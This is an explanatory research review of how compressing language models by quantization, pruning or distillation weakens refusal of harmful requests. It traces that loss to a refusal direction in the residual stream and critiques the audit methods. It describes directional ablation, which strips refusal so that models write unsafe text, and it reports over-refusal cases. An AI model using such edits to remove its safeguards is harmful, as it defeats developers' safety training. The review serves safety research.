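# Tracing Safety Loss in Compressed Language Models to Internal Directions

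## What would it mean to trace lost safety to a direction inside a model?

Compression makes a trained language model smaller or reduces the computation it needs, usually by storing its numbers less precisely or deleting some of them. Most chat models that people run on laptops and phones are compressed copies about a quarter of the original's size, often made by a third party with a single command. The developer tested the safety of the original, and those tests don't show whether the copy still refuses the same harmful requests. When it doesn't, researchers want to know what changed inside it.

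Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, documented such a case in Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model from Alibaba. Kaya cut each weight from 16 bits to 4 and gave the original and the 4-bit copy the same harmful requests, along with the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply, to test whether the model would carry on or back out. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and Kaya then read the pairs that received different labels. Only the 4-bit copy had gone on to produce harmful content in 34 pairs, and only the original had in 9.

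In each of the 34 cases, the prompt and the training are the same, and only the rounding of the weights differs. But rounding altered most of the model's roughly three billion weights, so saying that the weights changed explains very little. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models, points to a more specific possible cause, a change along a single direction in the model's internal state that governs refusal. If rounding weakened the signal along that direction, researchers could measure the loss, predict which copies are affected, and perhaps restore the signal.

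### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular prompt, and they differ at every layer and token. Compression usually changes the weights, but the activations produce the model's behaviour, so any explanation of changed behaviour has to show how the change in weights affects the activations.

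The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$. Each layer makes two additions to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

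The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. Both steps add their output to the vector, which accumulates contributions from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, including the tokens that begin a refusal.

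Suppose compression replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + E$, where $E$ is the compression error. For an input $u$, the matrix now produces $Wu + Eu$ instead of $Wu$. If the matrix writes into the residual stream, the extra vector $Eu$ is added there. The next layer then receives a slightly wrong vector and adds an error of its own. Tracing lost safety to a direction means finding out how much of this accumulated error lies along that direction, and whether that part changed the reply.

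### The kinds of compression

Quantization stores numbers at lower precision. The plainest version is round-to-nearest, which Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write for a group of weights $w$ and $N$ bits as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose four weights, −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, are stored at 4 bits. The largest magnitude is 0.80, so the step $\Delta$ is 0.80/8 = 0.10. The weights become −8, 3, 1 and 0 steps, which decode to −0.80, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.00. The compression error is 0, −0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. If the first weight had been −8.0, the step would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have rounded to zero. Because one large weight makes rounding coarser for every weight that shares its step, quantizers use a separate step for each small group of weights (64 in Kaya's default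 format).

Better quantizers round the weights in ways that limit the error in a layer's output. GPTQ, introduced by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), rounds the weights in a fixed order and adjusts those not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on a small sample of text stays close to the original. AWQ multiplies the weights that meet large activations by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which reduces the error where it would most affect the output. GGUF is a file format for the program llama.cpp that stores models at several precisions, and Q4_K_M is one of its common 4-bit quantization schemes.

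The reasoning behind AWQ also matters for safety. When Lin and colleagues rounded a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 3 bits, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 if they chose the weights with the largest activations passing through them, but only to 22.37 if they chose the largest weights. So errors of similar size in two weights can have very different effects, depending on the activations. Which activations count as large also depends on the sample text used to measure them, and using ordinary web text does not specifically protect the handling of harmful requests.

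Pruning sets weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input,

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2,$$

and removes the lowest scores among the weights that feed each output. Suppose one weight of 0.2 has an input of norm 30 and another of 0.5 has an input of norm 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2, while Wanda scores the two at 6 and 0.5 and deletes the other. Such lopsided inputs do occur: a few coordinates in large language models run about 100 times higher than the rest. With half the weights gone, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fell from 60.0% to 46.9% mean accuracy on seven tasks under magnitude pruning and to 54.2% under Wanda.

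Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Developers also combine it with pruning, as with the Polish-language model in *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026). A student can have fewer layers and shorter vectors than its teacher. In that case, we can't compute the matrix $E$ or compare the student's directions with the teacher's coordinate by coordinate. This is a problem for the methods in this field, which mostly assume that the two models share one activation space.

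Quantization can also leave the weights unchanged and round the key-value cache instead. This cache stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token, so that the model does not have to recompute them for the attention step. The cache grows with the length of the text, so operators round its contents to save memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, kept all weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache to 4. Mistral-7B then complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. The rounding error arises anew with each prompt and enters through attention, so inspecting the model's weights would not reveal it.

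Each combination of method and setting produces a different error, even from the same original model. In Kaya's study, AWQ, GPTQ and the default round-to-nearest format all use 4.50 bits per weight but contain different rounded values. The useful unit of study is therefore the build, meaning a compressed copy made with a particular method and settings. Findings about "4-bit models" are usually based on only a few builds.

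### Directions and projections

A direction is a vector of length one, $\hat{r}$, that researchers take to represent some property of the text or of the coming reply in the space of activations. The projection of an activation $x$ onto $\hat{r}$ is the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$, a single number that measures how strongly the property is present. For example, in two dimensions, if $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 10)$, the projection is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 10 = 11$. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of coordinates.

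The idea that a property corresponds to a direction inside a model is a hypothesis, though a well-supported one. Researchers have found usable directions for sentiment, truth and topic, among others. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and nearly all the work on compressed models builds on their procedure.

They began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the last few positions of the prompt, after the instruction has ended and before the reply begins. At each layer $l$ and position $i$ they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

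$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}, \qquad \mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|} \sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t),$$

where $\nu_i^{(l)}$ is the same average over the harmless set. This is the difference in means. The vector $r$ has a length, the distance between the two averages, and dividing by that length gives the unit vector $\hat{r}$.

Every layer and position yields a candidate, which makes well over a hundred in a model of 32 layers. A candidate separates harmful from harmless prompts by construction, and that alone doesn't show that the model uses it for anything. (The two sets differ in other ways too, such as vocabulary.) So Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates with two interventions, deliberate changes to the activations that show how behaviour responds. Directional ablation removes the component along the direction:

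$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x.$$

In the two-dimensional example this turns (5, 10) into (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is zero. They applied it at every layer and every token position, so that the direction never appears in the residual stream. Activation addition pushes the other way, at the one layer where the vector came from:

$$x' = x + r.$$

They kept the candidate whose ablation most reduced refusal of harmful prompts, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless ones and that ablating it barely changed the model's output on harmless text. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. Directions there may only encode the opening words of a refusal, and ablating them would block those words without changing whatever led the model to refuse.

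The result held in all 13 open chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction ablated, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing and produced unsafe text. With it added, they refused harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The effect of adding the direction varied in strength. On the harmless prompts reserved for selection, it brought the estimated log-odds of refusal to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, or near-certainty, but only to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, or roughly an even chance.

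Ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5. A model can therefore lose refusal almost entirely and keep its capability scores. When a compressed model does something similar, damage to the refusal direction is a plausible cause, but the ablation results don't prove it, because rounding error, unlike ablation, doesn't target a particular direction.

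Arditi and colleagues called their study an existence proof and did not claim to have found the best way to extract the direction. They also left open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Later work disputes whether one direction is enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

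Refusal is only one part of safety. A model can also state falsehoods, leak private data or treat groups of people unfairly, and these failures need not involve refusal. Even on harmful requests, whether a model refuses doesn't always determine whether its answer is safe. One ablated model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, didn't refuse but explained that the Earth is round. Another opened with a stock refusal phrase and then supplied the harmful outline anyway. Models may also represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusal, and found that the harmfulness signal can survive a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training) that suppresses the refusal. Research on compressed models focuses mostly on refusal, mainly because it is easy to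 count and has a known direction, so most of the evidence that follows concerns refusal.

### Four claims that an attribution needs

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) extracted refusal directions from pruned and quantized versions of two Llama models. They found that the direction had moved in the pruned versions and hardly at all in the quantized ones, and they named this movement as the source of the pruned models' loss of safety. This explanation is plausible, but it counts as an attribution only if four separate things are true.

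1. **The behaviour really shifted.** On 100 harmful requests, Chhabra and Khalili's magnitude-pruned Llama 2 answered 60% where the original answered 16%, and nobody would put that down to chance. Their Wanda builds answered 17%, a difference of one request. Small differences need care because individual replies are unstable. Kaya found that an 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, practically identical to the original in how well it predicts text, still received a different label on 9.6% of prompts. The changes ran in both directions and nearly cancelled, to a net 0.7 percentage points. What has to move is the paired shift, the difference in the rate between a build and its original on the same prompts, and it has to move by more than it does for a harmless build like that one.

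2. **Something inside changed by more than measurement noise.** A difference in means is an estimate from a sample of prompts. Draw another 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, repeat the extraction in the same untouched model, and the new direction won't coincide exactly with the old one. The similarity between two such estimates is the noise floor, and a build's direction has changed only if it falls clearly below that. The choice of layer and position needs the same caution. Two candidates may score almost equally well in the original, in which case a tiny disturbance can swap the winner although nothing of substance has moved.

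3. **The internal change tracks the behavioural change across builds.** Compression disturbs everything at once, so in any one build that became less safe, hundreds of internal measurements will have changed too, and most of them will be bystanders. With many builds of one model the bystanders can drop out: the builds that moved furthest along the direction should be the ones whose refusals changed most, and builds that behave like the original should show little movement. This can fail even when a single comparison looks perfect. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B build did have a lower projection onto the refusal direction than its original, just as one would predict from its behaviour. Kaya then found other builds whose projection had dropped nearly as far and which had not become more compliant.

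4. **Reversing the internal change restores the behaviour, and does so better than a control intervention.** Chhabra and Khalili amplified the original model's refusal direction in one layer of their pruned builds, and most of the attacks they tried then succeeded less often. But adding a refusal direction makes healthy models refuse too, yoga questions included. More refusal after such a repair is what one would expect whether or not the direction had been damaged in the first place.

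A sharper test would return only what went missing. Let $x_o$ and $x_b$ be the activations of the original and of the build on the same prompt, at the same layer and position. The edit

$$x_b' = x_b + \big(\hat{r}^\top x_o - \hat{r}^\top x_b\big)\,\hat{r}$$

sets the build's projection back to its value in the original and leaves every other component as compression left it. If the lost projection caused the lost refusals, the edit should bring back refusal on the prompts that flipped, without making the build refuse harmless requests that the original answers. An edit of the same size along some unrelated direction is the control, and it should do much less. Chhabra and Khalili ran no such control, so their repair shows that one can make a pruned model refuse more, and leaves open why it had come to refuse less.

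## What do overall scores miss when a compressed model becomes less safe?

People who compress a model usually check that it still works by measuring its perplexity or its accuracy on standard tests, or by comparing its answers with reference answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured quality and safety on the same builds to test the assumption that if these scores hold up, refusal does too.

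Kadadekar tested six open models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, at up to seven levels of precision in GGUF format, and added five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. The resulting 51 combinations of model and format include one baseline per model, either the 16-bit version or the most precise one available. Each combination answered about 735 prompts that test quality, including summaries, coding tasks and general questions. Another 468 prompts tested safety, with harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions meant to elicit false answers or social stereotypes. One of the main quality measures was BERTScore, which uses a language model's activations to compare an answer with a reference text.

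Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality improves or stays within 2 percentage points of the baseline while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine of the 45 compressed builds met this rule. A tenth build, Mistral-7B at the lowest GGUF precision, narrowly missed it.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
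| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Every refusal rate here is a multiple of 1/220, so each was apparently measured on 220 prompts. If so, Llama 3.2 1B refused 150 fewer of them under GPTQ, and the smallest loss among the nine is 27. Even Kaya's near-identical 8-bit build changed label on about a tenth of prompts. If a tenth of 220 labels flipped at random, with either direction equally likely, the net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.7$ replies. Random flips at that rate would be very unlikely to produce a loss of 27.

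The Q4_K_M builds also store weights at roughly 4 bits, but their refusal rates, as scored by an automatic judge, changed by at most 2.73 points across the six models, or about 6 replies in 220. The largest judged change was 56.82 points among the AWQ builds and 51.36 among the GPTQ builds. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks, so he doesn't recommend approving that format without testing.

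Differences in software, rather than in rounding, may explain why refusal held up better under GGUF than under AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the others in separate libraries. Such programs can differ in how they wrap a request in the markers that a chat model expects, and that alone could change refusals. The gain of more than 8 points in BERTScore is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Rounding error has no obvious way of improving a model's answers that much, so something else may have changed along with the weights.

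### Why a pooled correlation misleads

For each model, Kadadekar also computed the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure across that model's builds. Each of the 36 pairs of measures was positively correlated in at least one model and negatively correlated in at least one other. For example, BERTScore and refusal were positively correlated in three models and negatively correlated in the other three.

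An invented example shows what happens when someone pools such models. Suppose three builds of model A change in quality by 0, −5 and −10 points and in refusal by 0, −20 and −40. Three builds of model B change in quality by 0, +4 and +8 points and in refusal by 0, −10 and −20. The correlation between quality and refusal is +1 within A and −1 within B, but about +0.53 across all six builds, which suggests that better quality goes with more refusal. Anyone who relied on that pooled figure would pick the build of B with the highest quality, which lost the most refusals of the three B builds. This is Simpson's paradox, in which the trend across a whole collection differs from the trend within its groups.

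The sign splits are weaker evidence than "all 36" suggests. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six models would agree in sign in only about one of every 32 pairings. So the splits don't establish that the relationship reverses from model to model, because we would also see them if there were no relationship. In either case, quality is a poor guide to refusal. Kadadekar presents the splits as a screen for direction and rests the case on the hidden-danger builds.

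A larger evaluation supports the same conclusion. In *UNICOMP* (2026), von Rad, Cao and Geiger compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B by pruning, quantization and distillation, then measured what share of the original model's performance and reliability each of 17 builds kept. Retained performance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ethics scores, 0.73 with truthfulness scores and −0.04 with safety scores. Seventeen builds are too few to rule out a moderate correlation between performance and safety, but enough to show that safety doesn't track performance the way truthfulness does.

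Accuracy can also stay level while the individual answers change. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly may share all 70 correct answers or as few as 40. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Akcora and Leung, 2026) therefore proposes measuring the overlap in correct answers between an original model and its quantized copy. Perplexity is no more sensitive than accuracy. It rose by only 3% in the Mistral-7B model that refused less often after Xu and colleagues rounded its key-value cache.

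### Audits that disagree

The belief that quantization is safer than pruning goes back to *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Hong, Duan and colleagues. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), the 2024 paper also reported that compression can make a model more or less likely to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness.

Later results only partly fit the general ranking. Qwen2.5-7B kept 87% of its safety score under GPTQ and 77% after von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to remove half its weights. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse order, keeping 84% under GPTQ and just over 100% under Wanda.

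Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, come closest to contradicting Kadadekar. They tested nine chat models at 16 bits, at 8 bits under GPTQ and at 4 bits under AWQ, and used six judge models to score about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization in seven of the nine models. In SmolLM3-3B, which was the least safe before quantization, the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Their conclusion that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety fits most of the models they tested, but not SmolLM3-3B.

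*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 66 quantized variants of four models, using human ratings and automatic tests. No method was best across all models and precisions. At 4 bits, the loss of safety was generally small, but it varied with the method and model. QUIK did well on Llama but badly on Mistral, where AWQ was strongest, though AWQ showed weaknesses on Llama. At 2 bits the losses were larger, especially for Llama. Models trained further while simulating low precision tended to be less safe than models that were only rounded after training.

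Light compression may even make a model safer. *Compressed but Compromised?* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) found that pruning 10–30% of the weights, or quantizing to as few as 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. But *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B had a refusal "erosion rate" of 9% with 10% of its weights pruned and 14% with 20% pruned. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because an erosion rate, judging by its name, counts the refusals a model lost and not any it gained. The first study also tested jailbreaks, while the second tested plain harmful requests.

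The effects of other differences between the audits, such as the sample text used to calibrate each AWQ or GPTQ build, are harder to separate. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that early warnings about quantization and safety were based on a few methods that need no such text. On the whole, the evidence suggests that most 4-bit builds of well-trained models lose little safety and a minority lose a great deal. Neither the number of bits nor the name of the method reliably identifies that minority.

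### What a refusal rate hides

Testing refusal directly is clearly better than inferring it from quality, but a refusal rate can also mislead. A compressed model that refuses more harmful requests may be refusing more of everything, including harmless questions with alarming words in them, which researchers call over-refusal. Combined safety scores can hide over-refusal, or hide that a model refuses too little. The score von Rad and colleagues use averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and the handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous, each as a ratio to the original model's result. Suppose compression lowers a model's refusal of misuse from 90% to 70%, but also raises the share of harmless requests it answers from 60% to 73%. If jailbreak resistance is unchanged, the average of the three ratios is still almost exactly 100%.

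A damaged model can also look safe because it can no longer do much. Von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B with Wanda, removing two of every four weights. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 4.4%, but it kept 95.7% of its safety score. An attacker would get little useful help from such a model, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't show whether it still handles harmful requests as it did before pruning. In Kadadekar's study, by contrast, the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them.

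The refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. The simplest way to detect one is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I cannot". This misses refusals in unusual words and counts replies that apologise and then supply the harmful content as refusals. In Kadadekar's data, the largest gap between the refusal rates from keyword matching and the automatic judge was 65.45 points, for Mistral-7B at Q4_K_M. The 68-point fall in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ comes from keyword matching. The judge's refusal rates changed by no more than 51.36 points in any GPTQ build, so at least about 17 of those 68 points reflect the choice of scorer, though the remaining loss could still be very large.

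Kadadekar found that the wording of refusals does drift as safety falls. Models usually refuse with a few fixed openings, and the builds that lost the most refusals also had more varied openings and longer refusals. From this Kadadekar built a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index. It combines the changes in four features: the share of refusals that use the commonest opening, the proportion of distinct openings, the entropy (evenness of spread) of the openings, and the average length of a refusal. In symbols,

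$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. In Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the share of the commonest opening fell by 33.5 points and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average, for a score of 0.43. Kadadekar sends any build that scores 0.10 or more for full safety testing. That cutoff caught all ten of the builds in the table and cleared 23 of the 45.

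The screen did equally well when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and refitted the weights on the rest. But the features and the cutoff came from the same data, and Kadadekar warns against using them elsewhere without recalibration. The simplest alternative, the proportion of distinct openings alone, caught nine of the ten. Computing the score also requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has those replies could have a judge read them instead.

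Automatic judges also make mistakes. Kadadekar used the open model Gemma 3 12B as the main judge and had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two agreed on 89.9% of them, and on 91.1% of the replies to plain harmful requests. Claude was stricter about harmful content with disclaimers, but using its labels didn't change the category of any of the ten builds. This makes the large losses more credible, although the two models may make the same mistakes, and no human checked their labels. Von Rad and colleagues compared their two automatic scorers with human labels on 200 replies and found agreement of 97% and 91%.

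Agreement figures also need careful interpretation. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137*, an earlier report from the same project as Kadadekar's study, gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.013 between automated classifiers and judge models on a standard set of harmful requests. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. When nearly every reply is a refusal, two scorers can agree on most replies and still have a kappa near zero, because chance alone would make them agree that often. A near-zero kappa then means that they disagree about which few replies are the exceptions, which are the replies that matter most in a study of lost refusals.

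Even a perfect scorer would judge only one of the replies a model could give to a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Even without compression, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some settings and compliance under others. Decisions also flipped in Prasad and Pal's vulnerable models, on up to 53% of prompts at the highest temperature, even though average attack success changed little. Kadadekar held the decoding settings fixed, which keeps this variation out of the comparison but doesn't show how a build would behave under other settings.

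The format of a safety test also affects whether it detects a loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been deliberately modified not to refuse requests. It was much less safe than the original on their own open-ended questions, but a multiple-choice test, in which the model picks the safest option, didn't distinguish the two. The multiple-choice test measures whether a model can identify the safe answer, and a model can still do that after it has stopped refusing.

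Behavioural tests with enough prompts, a decent judge and a check on harmless requests can establish that a build is less safe than its original, but not why. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* describes a request for a phishing template that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused at 16 bits and fulfilled at 4, and attributes the change to rounding that suppressed a "safety alignment vector". The two replies would look the same if the 4-bit copy had failed to recognise the request as harmful, or had recognised it but narrowly favoured a different first word. Kadadekar examined the internals of 17 of the models and builds, but none of the four internal measures could reliably identify the dangerous ones.

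## Is a change in refusal caused by the compression error or by any disturbance of that size?

Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every weight in a model by a small amount. In some models, refusal may be so fragile that nearly any disturbance of that size, including any form of 4-bit rounding, would make them comply more often. Audit results would then differ because the audits tested different models. Alternatively, the outcome may depend on which weights went up and which went down, so two builds of the same model could change in opposite ways. Kaya tried to separate these explanations by disturbing chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns. This required a reliable shift in behaviour to explain, but individual labels turned out to be very unreliable.

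### Changed labels without a changed rate

In the main tests, Kaya had the models choose the most probable next token. Two of the models reproduced 100 replies word for word when rerun on the same 16-bit weights, so any difference between two builds came from the builds, not from variation between runs. Kaya then compared the original models with their 8-bit builds on 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply.

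| Model | 8-bit replies identical to the original's | Judged labels that changed | Paired shift in harmful replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 |

None of these shifts differs significantly from zero. If $b$ of $n$ prompts go from a harmful reply to a harmless one, and $c$ go the other way, then

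$$\text{churn} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{paired shift} = \frac{c - b}{n}.$$

An invented example shows how churn can be large while the shift is zero. Suppose a model complies with a prompt when its compliance score is above zero, and its scores on four prompts are +3.0, +0.2, −0.2 and −3.0. If rounding changes these scores by −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, they become +2.5, −0.3, +0.3 and −2.5. The model now refuses the second prompt and complies with the third, so churn is 50% and the shift is zero. If rounding instead adds 0.5 to all four scores, only the third label changes. Churn is lower, at 25%, but the model now complies with three prompts instead of two, a shift of +25 percentage points.

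In both cases, only the prompts near zero change, and real models behave similarly. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested 30 combinations of a quantizer and a reward model, which scores replies. In every combination, at least 88.9% of the decisions that changed were ones where the original model's preference was less than twice the typical size of the quantization noise. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found that the original model's uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than its confident ones. When a reply's opening is supplied and already compliant, many replies are probably close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a tiny change in the weights can alter an early token and everything after it.

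This is why Kaya judges a 4-bit build by its paired shift and uses the 8-bit build as a null comparison, in which nothing important should have changed. Churn at 4 bits was roughly double the 8-bit figure, but churn alone isn't evidence of harm. When Kaya sampled replies at random, two runs of the original Llama 3.2 3B disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original and a run of its 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%.

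### Two shifts of opposite sign

With the opening supplied, Kaya's judge model flagged harmful content in 18.0% of replies from the original Qwen2.5-3B and 24.2% of replies from its default 4-bit build, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Kaya also labelled replies by hand, without seeing which build had written them. Based on those labels, the increase was 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4).

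The size of the shift in the human labels is uncertain. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed. These split 34 to 9, with more harmful replies from the 4-bit build, which contributes 25 of 562 prompts, or 4.4 points, to the estimate. The other 15 points come from 50 pairs that Kaya drew at random from the 461 on which the judge's labels matched. Half of those 50 represent 393 prompts, so a single pair among them can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The 34-to-9 split is still good evidence for the direction of the shift.

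The judge and Kaya also applied different standards for what counts as harmful. Most replies reached the 128-token limit, and the judge tended to label a reply harmful only if the harmful content had already appeared, while Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B, both below the minimum of 0.60 that Kaya had set in advance. Kaya was also the only annotator. With Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that defines harm somewhat differently, the measured shift for Qwen2.5-3B was +11.0 points.

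The other two models didn't shift in this test. In Llama 3.2 3B the judge changed 104 of its 562 labels, 52 in each direction. A non-significant result like this could also come from a test with too few prompts to detect anything, as Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, points out. To show that two models are equivalent, one has to declare a margin $m$ and show that the difference lies inside it. If the true difference is zero, Singh's formula for the number of prompts needed to have an 80% chance of showing this is

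$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $p_d$ is the churn. For the 18.5% churn in Llama 3.2 3B, a margin of 5 points takes about 460 prompts and a margin of 2 points about 2,860. Kaya's 562 were enough for the wider margin, and both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B passed that test under the judge's labels. The human labels were too few to settle it.

Llama 3.2 3B's compliance did change when the model wrote the opening of its reply itself. Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. Compliance fell by 1.3 points in the 8-bit build, which was not significant. No humans labelled the replies in this test, but scoring with Llama Guard also showed a drop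 for the 4-bit build, of 7.2 points.

Kaya had first seen the effect on 200 other jailbreak prompts and then predicted its sign for the 400 held-out prompts. The results for Qwen3-4B show why fresh prompts were necessary. Its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often than the original on the first 200, but only 3.8 points more often on the held-out 400, a difference that was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B also showed no significant shift on the held-out prompts.

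The 4-bit Llama build isn't necessarily safer than its original, because it also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 points more often. Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance. General loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts well either. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, worsened each model's prediction of ordinary replies the most, but it shifted Qwen2.5-3B by only −0.7 points in the test with a supplied opening.

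### Building a disturbance of the same size

*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison between quantization and artificial noise of equal size. On a word-prediction task, the two did similar damage in the BLOOM models, while artificial noise did much more damage in the LLaMA models. Kaya applied the comparison to refusal and added controls made from the real rounding error.

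Every control adds some version of the compression error $E$ to the original weights $W$. The table shows each control applied to the four weights rounded earlier, −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. For these weights, the length of $E$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about 0.054.

| Build | What it adds to the weights | Resulting weights | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error, $W + E$ | 0, −0.03, −0.02, −0.04 | −0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.054 |
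| Mirror, $W - E$ | 0, +0.03, +0.02, +0.04 | −0.80, 0.36, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.054 |
| Shuffled | −0.03, −0.04, 0, −0.02 | −0.83, 0.29, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.054 |
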